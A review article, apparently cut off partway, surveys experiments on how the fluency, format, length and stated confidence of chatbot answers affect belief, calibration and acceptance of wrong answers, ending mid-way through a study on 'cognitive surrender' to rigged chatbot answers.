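# Effects of Repeated Language Model Use on Belief Revision and Acceptance of Fluent Claims

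## Belief revision, fluency and uncritical acceptance: what the terms mean and how they are measured

Large language models are computer systems that learn from very large collections of text to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and many people now ask chatbots questions they would once have looked up or asked a friend. The answers come in clear, well-ordered prose whether or not the content is right. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that how easily people take in a statement can affect whether they believe it. Researchers now want to know how this affects people who get much of their information in an easy form and go back to the same source day after day.

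Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims. The first is that fluent wording makes a person more likely to accept a claim when they read it. The second is that people accept more of what a language model tells them the longer they use it. The third, and most ambitious, is that repeated use changes how people revise their beliefs in general, including on matters where they have no AI to consult. Evidence for one of these claims provides little support for the others. For example, someone might accept a fluent wrong answer on the first day, be embarrassed by it, and become warier afterwards. Someone else might trust a chatbot more each month because it keeps turning out to be right, but treat newspapers and doctors the same as before.

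It is often reasonable to accept answers from a system that is usually right. Acceptance is uncritical when someone adopts a claim without the scrutiny that its source, stakes and plausibility call for. A chatbot's answer about a drug dose, for example, needs much more checking than its answer about the year of a film.

### Revision as a change of probability

Belief revision is a change in what a person believes, or in how strongly they believe it, after they receive new information. Researchers usually make this precise by expressing a belief as a probability. Bayes' rule then determines how much that probability should change.

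Suppose a woman thinks it 30% likely that a certain film was shot in Spain. She asks a source that gets yes/no questions of this kind right 90% of the time, and the answer is yes. Now imagine 100 questions on which she starts from the same 30%. The true answer is yes in 30 of them, and the source answers yes to 27 of those. The true answer is no in the other 70, and the source wrongly answers yes to 7. She therefore hears yes 34 times, and 27 of those are correct:

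P(true, given a yes) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If a source is right 90% of the time, a reader is correct to move from 0.3 to 0.79 after one yes, even though the jump may look gullible. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the same answer should move her only to 0.39. If polished prose leads her to treat the 60% source as a 90% one, she will end up at 0.79 even though her arithmetic is correct. This is one plausible way fluency could do harm, by inflating a reader's estimate of how reliable the source is.

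Bayes' rule also determines how much a repeated answer should change her belief. Her probability should rise from 0.79 to about 0.97 if a second, independent source of the same quality also answers yes, but it should stay at 0.79 if the first source merely repeats itself. Asking the same chatbot the same question twice is much closer to the second case.

Researchers measure belief revision by recording people's beliefs before and after they read an answer and comparing the two. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a single online experiment in which 304 people rated factual claims from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true), read an AI-generated answer, and rated the claims again. Participants could not choose 50%, so they had to lean one way. A "belief switch" meant crossing the midpoint, and a "belief shift" was the distance moved towards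 or away from the AI's position. A reader who goes from 20% to 45% has shifted by 25 points without switching, while one who goes from 45% to 55% has switched with a shift of only 10. A study that recorded only true-or-false verdicts would miss the larger shift. In a surprising number of trials, people moved *against* the AI's position, often because they had misread which side the answer took, so before-and-after scores partly measure comprehension.

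When the answer is a quantity, the common measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Suppose a man guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, hears a suggestion of 80, and settles on 70. His weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that he ignored the advice, and 1 that he adopted it fully.

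A weight of 0.75 reduced his error from 38 to 8 if the jar holds 78 sweets, but raised it from 5 to 25 if the jar holds 45. Researchers therefore cannot identify over-reliance, which means following a system's answer when one's own judgement or a check would have done better, from the weight alone. The measure is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first guess, because the divisor is then tiny and a trivial change of mind can produce a weight of 3 or −2. Researchers commonly cap or discard such cases.

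### Ease of reading and the illusory truth effect

Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to read and understand. *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) ties the term to the speed and accuracy of the processing itself, and distinguishes perceptual from conceptual fluency. Perceptual fluency is the ease of identifying what is physically there, such as the letters on a screen, and conceptual fluency is the ease of processing meaning. Many things affect fluency, and Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2020), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting and print, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

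Contrast and accent can affect how easy a statement is to process, and people can take that ease as a sign of truth even though neither has any bearing on whether the statement is true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) attributes this to people being more sensitive to their feelings than to the source of those feelings. Ease is sometimes a reasonable cue, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one and may deserve more belief because it is coherent. People make a mistake when they give the same credit to ease that comes from something else, such as contrast or accent.

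Repetition is the best-studied of those other origins. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, on three occasions two weeks apart. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and similar fields, and were plausible, but few students were likely to know them. One false statement, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023), was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Some statements were repeated in later sessions. Their ratings rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. Psychologists now use the term "illusory truth effect" for the tendency to rate a repeated statement as truer than a new one.

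Researchers measure the effect of repetition on how true a statement seems in two ways. They compare a person's ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounters (within items), or they compare ratings of repeated and new statements in the same test (between items). Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies and found that the effect was larger between items, at about half a standard deviation, compared with 0.39 within items.

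A much bigger analysis has since brought the estimate down a little. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report suspiciously large effects, and after a correction for this the average came to 0.37 standard deviations. That is a small effect but a dependable one. It also varies a good deal with the circumstances:

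- News headlines gave 0.17, against 0.41 for the trivia-like statements that most studies use.
- When participants had to judge the truth of a statement at the first encounter, the effect fell to 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they only read or listened, it was 0.47.
- Restating the gist in other words worked at least as well as repeating the exact sentence, though only 16 of the 366 measurements tested this.
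- General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Specific signs that a particular statement was false, such as feedback or an opening like "it is unlikely that", reversed the effect on average.

The contrast between judging and merely reading probably matters most for chatbots, since a person who asks a question and takes in the reply is much closer to merely reading than to judging. However, Ye and colleagues note that the protection gained by judging early seems to wear off after about two days.

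The effect of repetition weakens with time. Henderson, Simons and Barr, in *The trajectory of truth*, tested people immediately, a day, a week and a month after the first exposure, and found the effect at every delay, though it shrank as the delay grew. Across all four delays, repeated statements were rated 4.52 on average and new ones 4.14. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, likewise found a smaller effect after one week than after ten minutes in an experiment with 97 students. Both studies measured how long the effect of an earlier exposure lasts, so we cannot infer from them what hundreds of exposures would do to a daily chatbot user.

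A higher rating also may not amount to a belief. A participant who moves from "probably false" to "not sure" on a trivia question may never think of it again, let alone act on it. *Illusory implications* (2025) argues that incidental exposure to an idea can produce real beliefs, but most of the classic work measures only the rating.

### Fluency of style

Repetition makes a statement feel easy because the reader has met it before. Style can make a claim feel easy even to someone who has never come across it. A chatbot can supply both by writing well and restating the same point across replies, but the evidence for the effects of repetition and style is far from equal.

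*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports the classic experiment on ease of reading without repetition. In it, 229 undergraduates each judged whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white background in colours that were either easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier ones true somewhat more often than chance. The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, or a third of the usual effect of repetition.

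The effect of perceptual fluency on judged truth may be smaller still. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which high-contrast colours made statements easier to read, as shown by faster reading times, but people did not judge those statements truer. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had supposed.

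Colour contrast is a poor proxy for good prose. A language model adds mostly conceptual fluency, through plain syntax, an orderly sequence of points and familiar vocabulary. These qualities are hard to separate from content, since a clear explanation often contains more reasons as well as better sentences. So the figure of 0.37 for repetition does not carry over to style, and experiments have to vary an answer's wording while holding its substance fixed.

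People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes experiments in which Christian Unkelbach first trained participants on statements where the easy-to-read ones tended to be false. Afterwards, participants leaned towards believing the hard-to-read ones. If experience shapes the link between ease and truth, a long-term chatbot user who keeps finding errors in fluent answers might come to trust fluency less, and one who never finds them might come to trust it more. This is conjecture for chatbots. The training worked because participants got feedback on every answer, which ordinary users seldom get.

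### Discernment and the readiness to believe

Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and is easily confused with a general readiness to believe or doubt. For example, a group might accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, then 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones after some weeks with a chatbot. The group has become readier to accept claims in general, but its discernment has not changed, because the gap between the two rates is still 40 points. The change would look like harm if only false claims were measured, or like progress if only true ones were.

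How such a shift affects accuracy depends on how many of the claims people go on to read are true. If half are false, as in many experiments, the group gets 70% of its verdicts right both before and after. If nine in ten are true, its accuracy rises from 78% to 86%, with no gain in discernment. An experiment with many false statements can therefore make trust look more harmful than it is in ordinary use, while mostly true statements can hide the harm. Whether discernment appears to change also depends on the formula. Some researchers use d′, a measure from signal detection theory that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and by that measure the same group's discernment would rise from about 1.10 to 1.28.

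The distinction is central to a dispute over whether knowledge protects people from the effects of repetition. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. This challenged the early assumption that repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" would not sway anyone who knows about the Pacific. They compared two possible explanations. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory, rely on ease of processing only if the search fails, and guess if neither gives them an answer. In the fluency-first model, people sometimes answer "true" because a statement is easy to process, without searching their memory.

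Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, set out what each model implies for discernment. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, and F the chance of going by ease when that option arises. The gap between the acceptance of true and of false statements is then:

- knowledge first: K
- fluency first: (1 − F) × K

If K is 0.4, guesses split evenly, and fluency (F) has no effect on new statements, both models predict that people accept 70% of new true statements and 30% of new false ones. If repetition raises F to 0.2, both models predict that people accept 76% of repeated true statements. The knowledge-first model predicts that they accept 36% of repeated false statements, and the fluency-first model predicts 44%. Repetition therefore makes people more willing to say "true" in both models, but reduces their discernment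 only in the fluency-first model. There, the gap between acceptance of true and false statements falls from 40 to 32 percentage points.

The fluency-first model fitted the data of Fazio and colleagues. Schmidt and Heck's own three experiments also suggested that repetition reduces discernment, but if people know more about true statements than about false ones, the experiments could not rule out that repetition only shifted people's readiness to judge statements true. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, object that the earlier studies could not settle the matter, partly because a false statement counted as "known" when only 60% of a separate group had got it right. In their two single-session experiments with 324 people, the knowledge-first model did better. Repetition still slightly raised belief in blatantly implausible statements,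 by 0.17 standard deviations compared with 0.37 for true ones. It seems safe to accept that knowledge gives only partial protection, but whether repetition damages discernment is still open.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Researchers usually collect a confidence rating with each judgement, often on a scale that starts at 50% for a guess, and compare the average confidence with the share correct.

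A person can be well calibrated without good discernment. Someone who answers "50%" to every item in a half-true list is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished the true items from the false ones. Confidence can also rise while accuracy stays the same. *The illusory certainty* (2024) reports that repetition raises confidence in this way, whether or not the statement is true. Stump and colleagues suggest that a confident person may then stop looking for more information. For chatbot use, this could matter as much as outright error, since people check what they feel unsure about.

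### What each kind of evidence can show

Almost everything above comes from experiments on trivia, most of which lasted an hour or less. Research on language models uses a wider range of methods, which differ sharply in what they can show about repeated use.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can show about repeated use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session experiment | Assign people at random to different answers or tools and measure their judgements at once | Nothing directly; it isolates the effect of one answer or conversation | The effect may fade, or people may adapt |
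| Multi-week study | Follow the same people, ideally with random assignment to use or non-use | Whether acceptance, discernment or calibration changes over time | People drop out, and the comparison group may use chatbots anyway |
| Survey | Ask people about their use, trust and habits | Whether frequent users differ from others | It cannot tell whether use changed people or certain people chose to use more |
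| Usage record | Analyse logs of real conversations | How often people return, what they ask, how often they push back | Logs rarely reveal what users believed, or whether they checked elsewhere |

Even a multi-week study cannot show that chatbot use changes belief revision in general if participants have access to the chatbot throughout. People who check claims less while a good tool is available may be saving effort sensibly, and would check again without it. Researchers therefore need an unassisted test, which measures how people judge claims after the AI has been taken away, ideally on new topics and with information from other sources. Only such a test can distinguish a habit of consulting a chatbot from what some researchers call belief offloading, in which people rely on a system to form and maintain their beliefs. The study also needs a comparison group that takes the same tests,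 because people get better at a test by repeating it.

Identifying which people change is even harder. When psychologists measured the illusory truth effect twice in the same people, the first score hardly predicted the second. Comparing responses to a handful of statements before and after use can detect a shift in a large group's average, but it would not reliably show whether a particular user had become more credulous.

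## Whether presentation alone makes a claim more believable

Four research teams have tested whether presentation affects belief by varying the format, length, detail or stated confidence of language models' answers. They had mixed success holding everything else constant, and each participant took part in a single sitting.

### The same words as a chat, a web page or a forum post

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence on format from two online experiments with 556 and 666 people. Participants received short answers to general questions, such as how many people died on the Titanic or what to do if you meet a wolf. One group read the answers as static encyclopedia pages, another watched a recording of a chatbot typing them out, and a third listened to a voice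 assistant. The first experiment imitated Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa, and the second added versions without brand names.

Each answer's content was the same in every format. Half of the answers each participant received were accurate and half contained errors, some of which a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. The faulty answer about wolves, for instance, advised people to make loud noises so that the wolf would not notice them. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

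Format affected these ratings. Anderl and colleagues measured effect sizes with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect and 0.06 is a medium one. The effect of format on the ratings was 0.11 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second. Its effect on discernment was smaller, at 0.03 and 0.02.

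In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they heard the answers than when they read them on a static page. The evidence that a typing chatbot has the same effect is weaker. In the first experiment, people did not do reliably worse with the chatbot than with static text, since chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in five. In the second they did worse, and chance alone would produce that gap about three times in a hundred. Brand names made no difference.

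Measured fluency did not explain the effect. After rating all the answers, participants reported how comprehensible, clear and easy to understand the information had been. On a seven-point scale, the first experiment's averages were 5.97 for static text, 5.95 for the chatbot and 5.61 for the voice assistant, whose answers people found the most credible. The order was the same in the second experiment. People who found the information easier to understand tended to rate it as more credible, as fluency theory predicts. But the conversational formats were no easier to follow, so something else must have made them more believable. Each participant gave only one rough self-report covering good and bad answers together, which could have missed a small difference.

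The conversational formats gave people a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, this sense averaged 3.72 for the chatbot and 2.49 for static text. It was also associated with higher credibility, but no experiment varied it independently, so it may be a by-product rather than a cause. Participants only watched recordings, and a real conversation might strengthen the effect.

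The same people said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, but their ratings of the actual answers showed the opposite. A survey that asked only about general trust would have been misleading about those ratings.

A more recent experiment used health claims. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people, most of them young women, four short texts in Polish. Two were true (warm foot baths can help with a fever, and vitamin C does not prevent infections) and two were false (drinking urine is good for you, and 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication). Each participant saw all four as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

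| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Format made no reliable difference to how credible readers found the true texts. They rated the false texts about 0.4 points higher as a chatbot reply than as an article, a little under half a standard deviation, and about 0.7 points higher as a forum post. The conversational formats therefore made readers somewhat worse at distinguishing true from false, rather than simply more willing to believe everything. Readers could still tell the two apart in every format, and even the false forum posts averaged below the neutral midpoint of 3. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero had predicted that the chatbot would be more credible than the article overall, but found no reliable difference.

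The researchers suggest that fluent language may mask errors in chatbot replies. This is an odd explanation for their result, because they matched the texts across the formats, and the forum post gained more than the chatbot did. Other differences between the formats seem more likely to be the cause. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, while the forum post had voting controls and a username that hinted at medical expertise. The experiment also used only two false claims, so one unusual text could account for much of the result.

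Both experiments suggest that people notice errors less well in a conversation than on a page. This may be because readers hold an article or an encyclopedia to a higher standard, so the same mistake damages its credibility more, but neither team tested this explanation.

### Long explanations and the calibration gap

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question. These probabilities are a kind of internal confidence, and they track correctness fairly well. Users seldom see them and have to judge from the model's prose how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the model's internal confidence and users' confidence in its answers.

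The main experiments had 301 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw exam-style multiple-choice questions and others saw trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which have all long been superseded.

Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. The first is calibration error. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

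calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose people are 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 20 are right. Their calibration error is 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.18.

The other measure, discrimination, is a form of discernment applied to the model's answers. It is how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

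| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, usual explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | Discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

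The calibration gap is the difference between a model's calibration error and the error in people's confidence in the model. It was small for GPT-4o but large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated how often those two models were right. People could tell right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, whichever model had written the explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

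People are probably less overconfident in ordinary use than this experiment suggests. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spread evenly over the range of the model's confidence, so hard questions were over-represented. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. Someone who sensibly expected it to be right 85% of the time would have looked badly overconfident. This problem affects the discrimination gap less, because the gap does not depend on people's overall confidence.

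Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length by having the models write long explanations, short ones, and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the bare statements nine. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in bare statements. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

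Length affects content as well as presentation, since a hundred words of explanation contain reasons that nine words do not. Those reasons were no use to these readers, most of whom lacked the knowledge to assess them. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) points out that many models give an answer, explain it and then restate it, so the repetition in a long reply may also make it a little more believable through the illusory truth effect.

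### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The same experiments varied how sure the explanation sounded. People were most confident in answers that opened with "I am sure", less so with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". This is reasonable if the wording reflects the model's internal confidence, but a model's usual explanations sound much the same whether that confidence is high or low.

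When the wording matched the model's confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models, though their discrimination remained worse than the model's own (last column of the table). Steyvers and colleagues had shown participants the three phrases in a balanced mix and afterwards kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, so nobody used a live system that worked this way. For GPT-3.5, the matching phrase was "not sure" up to a confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that.

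They chose these cut-offs based on performance on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was about 0.65 instead of 0.69. This is still higher than the 0.59 people achieved with the usual explanations.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also change what it argues. One short, unsure explanation of a physics answer ended by naming a different answer as correct. Steyvers and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 81 people, using explanations that the models had rewritten from their originals in a more or less certain tone. The improvement was similar, at 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2. This is fairly good evidence that tone matters even when the reasons stay roughly the same.

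Better wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. People who are free to look things up might benefit more from the warning, but this experiment could not test this.

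### Changing sides and moving by degrees

Steyvers and colleagues measured trust in the model's answer, which is not quite the same as what a person comes to believe. Wu and colleagues measured the beliefs themselves, both as switches (changing sides) and as shifts (moving by degrees).

People switched to the AI's position in 21% of trials. In another 38%, they moved towards its position without switching sides, mostly by becoming more confident in something they already believed.

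Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. The AI answers varied in detail (low or high) and tone (hedged, neutral or emphatic). Hedged answers used phrases like "I'm not sure", emphatic ones used words like "undoubtedly", and neutral ones, the models' default, used neither. A low-detail answer had one citation and one key fact, and a high-detail answer had at least two of each, plus statistics.

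Removing the hedges from a low-detail answer roughly doubled the odds of a belief switch and increased the average shift towards the AI by 5.8 points out of 100. Compared with hedging, emphatic wording increased the shift by only 3.4 points and had no reliable effect on switches. Adding detail to a hedged answer more than doubled the odds of a switch and added 3.7 points to the shift.

Wu and colleagues infer that overconfident language can strengthen or weaken a belief but discourages people from changing sides. They may be right, but the evidence is thin because a yes-or-no measure detects small effects less easily than a sliding scale. Emphatic wording could have had a modest effect on switching that the measure missed. The safer conclusion is that hedging reduces influence and that emphatic wording is no more persuasive than neutral wording. Since models write in a neutral tone by default,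 they are already close to their most persuasive.

Hedging also seems to push some people away from the AI's position. Participants moved away from it after about 23% of hedged answers, compared with about 18% of unhedged answers. Some may have taken "I'm not sure" as a reason to believe the opposite, though misreading mattered more.

The AI was always right about the factual claims, so anyone who moved towards its answer was moving towards the truth, and not all of this influence should be treated as gullibility. Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, so they still got one claim in five wrong after reading a correct answer, even though Wu and colleagues had excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. If anything, participants relied on the AI too little. The design cannot show whether detail or a confident tone would have persuaded people of false claims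 just as well.

Detail is also more than presentation. A reader who believes an answer more because it cites two sources instead of one may be reasoning well, as long as the sources are real and support the claim.

### Whether fluency is the cause

Writers on chatbots often cite fluency to explain this sort of result. *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, attributes people's trust to "surface cues such as fluency, confidence, and responsiveness". These cues usually occur together, which makes the explanation plausible but hard to test. The experiments varied one or two cues at a time, but other things changed as well. Only one of the four teams asked how easy the answers were to process.

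| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What else changed | Measured fluency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | Voice, typed chat or static page | Type of source, pace, sense of a conversation partner | Yes, by self-report |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Chat, article or forum | Apparent author, images, layout | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated confidence | Number of reasons, sometimes the argument itself | No |
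| Wu and colleagues | Detail and stated confidence | Citations, facts and statistics | No |

Fluency also doesn't explain the format results well. Repetition makes both true and false statements more believable, and a general feeling of ease should have done the same. But in the Polish experiment only the false texts became more believable, although the true ones averaged about 3.2 out of 5 and had plenty of room to rise. It seems more likely that the conversational formats made people less inclined to look for faults, which would help a false text more than a true one.

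A study published in September 2026 shows how easily researchers can see effects of fluency that their results don't establish. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Fluency Trap" in which people trust polished text because polish used to be a sign of competence. In the study, 81 people rated three short texts, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were accurate, and others were fabricated in the same scholarly style, with details such as a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Without a label, the fabricated texts averaged 6.28 and the accurate texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

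This shows that people could not spot the inventions, but because every text was fluent, it doesn't show that fluency was the reason. A reader who knows nothing about ancient China would probably have missed the Hua Dynasty in clumsy prose too. The topics also differed. Without a label, the accurate text was always about quantum computing, while the inventions were about silk or matcha. Some participants said they relied on style, and one judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed". People are often wrong about what influenced them, so these accounts are a reason to compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same text.

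A sidebar showing how many of a text's claims had been checked had a much larger effect. With it, accurate texts averaged 8.08 and invented ones 3.93. But Zhang and colleagues had set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right. When they tested an automatic version on 200 model answers, its score separated true answers from false ones barely better than chance. An inaccurate sidebar might mislead readers as much as an accurate one could help them tell true claims from false ones.

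*Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes closest to varying polish itself. It examines how texts change as they pass from one AI to another. Participants read two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive, either in the original or after a long chain of transmissions. They rated the transmitted versions 0.5 to 1.0 points more credible on a seven-point scale. This may be partly because the AIs made cautious statements firmer, but the assertive text had less caution to lose, and its rating still rose from 3.65 to 4.41. That rise is the most suggestive evidence for an effect of polish, though transmission may have changed the content as well as the style. Participants' intentions to act did not rise to match.

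In a controlled study reported in *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw pairs of AI responses, one objectively better than the other, and chose the one they found more trustworthy. Many chose the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Of these qualities, only clarity is close to fluency, and the study did not vary the three separately, so it cannot show whether presentation alone led participants to trust the worse responses.

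Researchers could run a cleaner test by writing each answer, whether its claim is true or false, in both plain and awkward prose while keeping the reasons, length, stated confidence and named source the same. They would also need to check, using reading times or ratings, that the plain versions were easier to process. If readers then found the plain versions more credible, fluency would be a fair explanation. Comparing the gains for true and false claims would show whether fluency had made readers worse at telling them apart. Until someone reports a test like this, the effect of fluent style on belief in chatbot answers remains plausible but unproven.

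### Where presentation made no difference

Several attempts to change belief through ease or appearance have failed, and they deserve as much weight as the successes. Aktepe and Heck, among others, found weak results for colour contrast. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* reports two preregistered experiments in which people wrote down either a few or many reasons to trust or distrust a headline. A few reasons are easier to produce, and that ease should have made the conclusion feel more convincing, but it did not change how credible people found real or fake news, even under time pressure. One explanation is that writing out reasons makes people think carefully, which is when feelings of ease matter least. If so, the result may not apply to someone skimming a chatbot's reply.

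Improving picture quality is another way to make information easier to take in. *From AI labels to trust* reports an experiment in which better quality in AI-generated instructional videos had no significant direct effect on trust, on how authentic the videos seemed, or on whether people intended to share them. The researchers did not measure fluency, and even the lower-quality videos may have been easy enough to follow, in which case the experiment changed how sharp the videos looked without changing how easy they were to understand.

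Source labels may also matter less than people expect. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which policy messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Neither this increase nor judgements of the message's accuracy differed significantly between messages attributed to an AI, messages attributed to a human expert, and unlabelled messages. If source labels have so little effect, people's beliefs about the source probably don't fully explain the differences between formats. But a label at the top of a political message is a much weaker cue than a whole page designed to look like a chat.

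Anderl and colleagues cite research in which Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text were equally credible when ChatGPT's conversational side was less obvious. Together with their own mixed result for the typing chatbot, this suggests that the effect of a chat format depends on how much it feels like a conversation.

Ease of processing may still affect belief in some cases, but these null results make it unlikely that improving a claim's presentation will reliably make the claim more believable.

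### Hints about repeated exposure

All this evidence comes from single sittings, but two of the experiments offer small clues about repeated exposure. In one, Wu and colleagues found that people moved further towards the AI's position as the session went on, by about 0.15 points per item, or between 3 and 4 points from the first of the 25 items to the last. That is about as large as the effect of adding detail. The session typically took half an hour, and nobody told participants whether the AI had been right. They may have come to trust it because its factual answers kept sounding plausible, or they may have grown tired and less careful.

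Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found no sign that people who used language models often believed the chatbot's texts more than people who seldom used them. The correlation was 0.01 overall and −0.06 for the false texts. With 146 people in the chatbot group, the true overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.17, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Because the study compared different people, it also cannot show how any of them changed.

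## Accepting wrong chatbot answers to reasoning problems

Participants in the experiments above could not settle most of the questions themselves, but people can often check a proposed answer to a reasoning puzzle with a minute's thought. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people do check when a chatbot offers the answer. They ran three preregistered experiments, in which each person took part in a single sitting. Their pooled analysis covers 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They call what they found "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny.

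### The puzzles and the rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Gizmodo's *Cognitive Surrender Is a New and Useful Term* gives a well-known example. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people are tempted to answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time. Participants got seven problems of this kind, reworded because many people have seen the originals.

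On a typical trial, a participant read a problem on a screen with a built-in chat window running ChatGPT (GPT-4o). She could ignore the window, ask for a hint or paste in the whole problem, and then type any answer she chose. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. On the widget problem, for example, it would have argued for either 5 minutes, the right answer, or 100 minutes with equal confidence. It behaved normally on any other subject. Participants did not know about the hidden instructions.

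In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw argued that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. That freedom makes the experiments more realistic but some results harder to interpret, because people probably opened the chat more often on the puzzles they found hard.

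### Right and wrong advice

In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. The roughly one third who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of them. People with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Right answers therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong answers lowered it by 14 (Shaw and Nave's summary gives 15).

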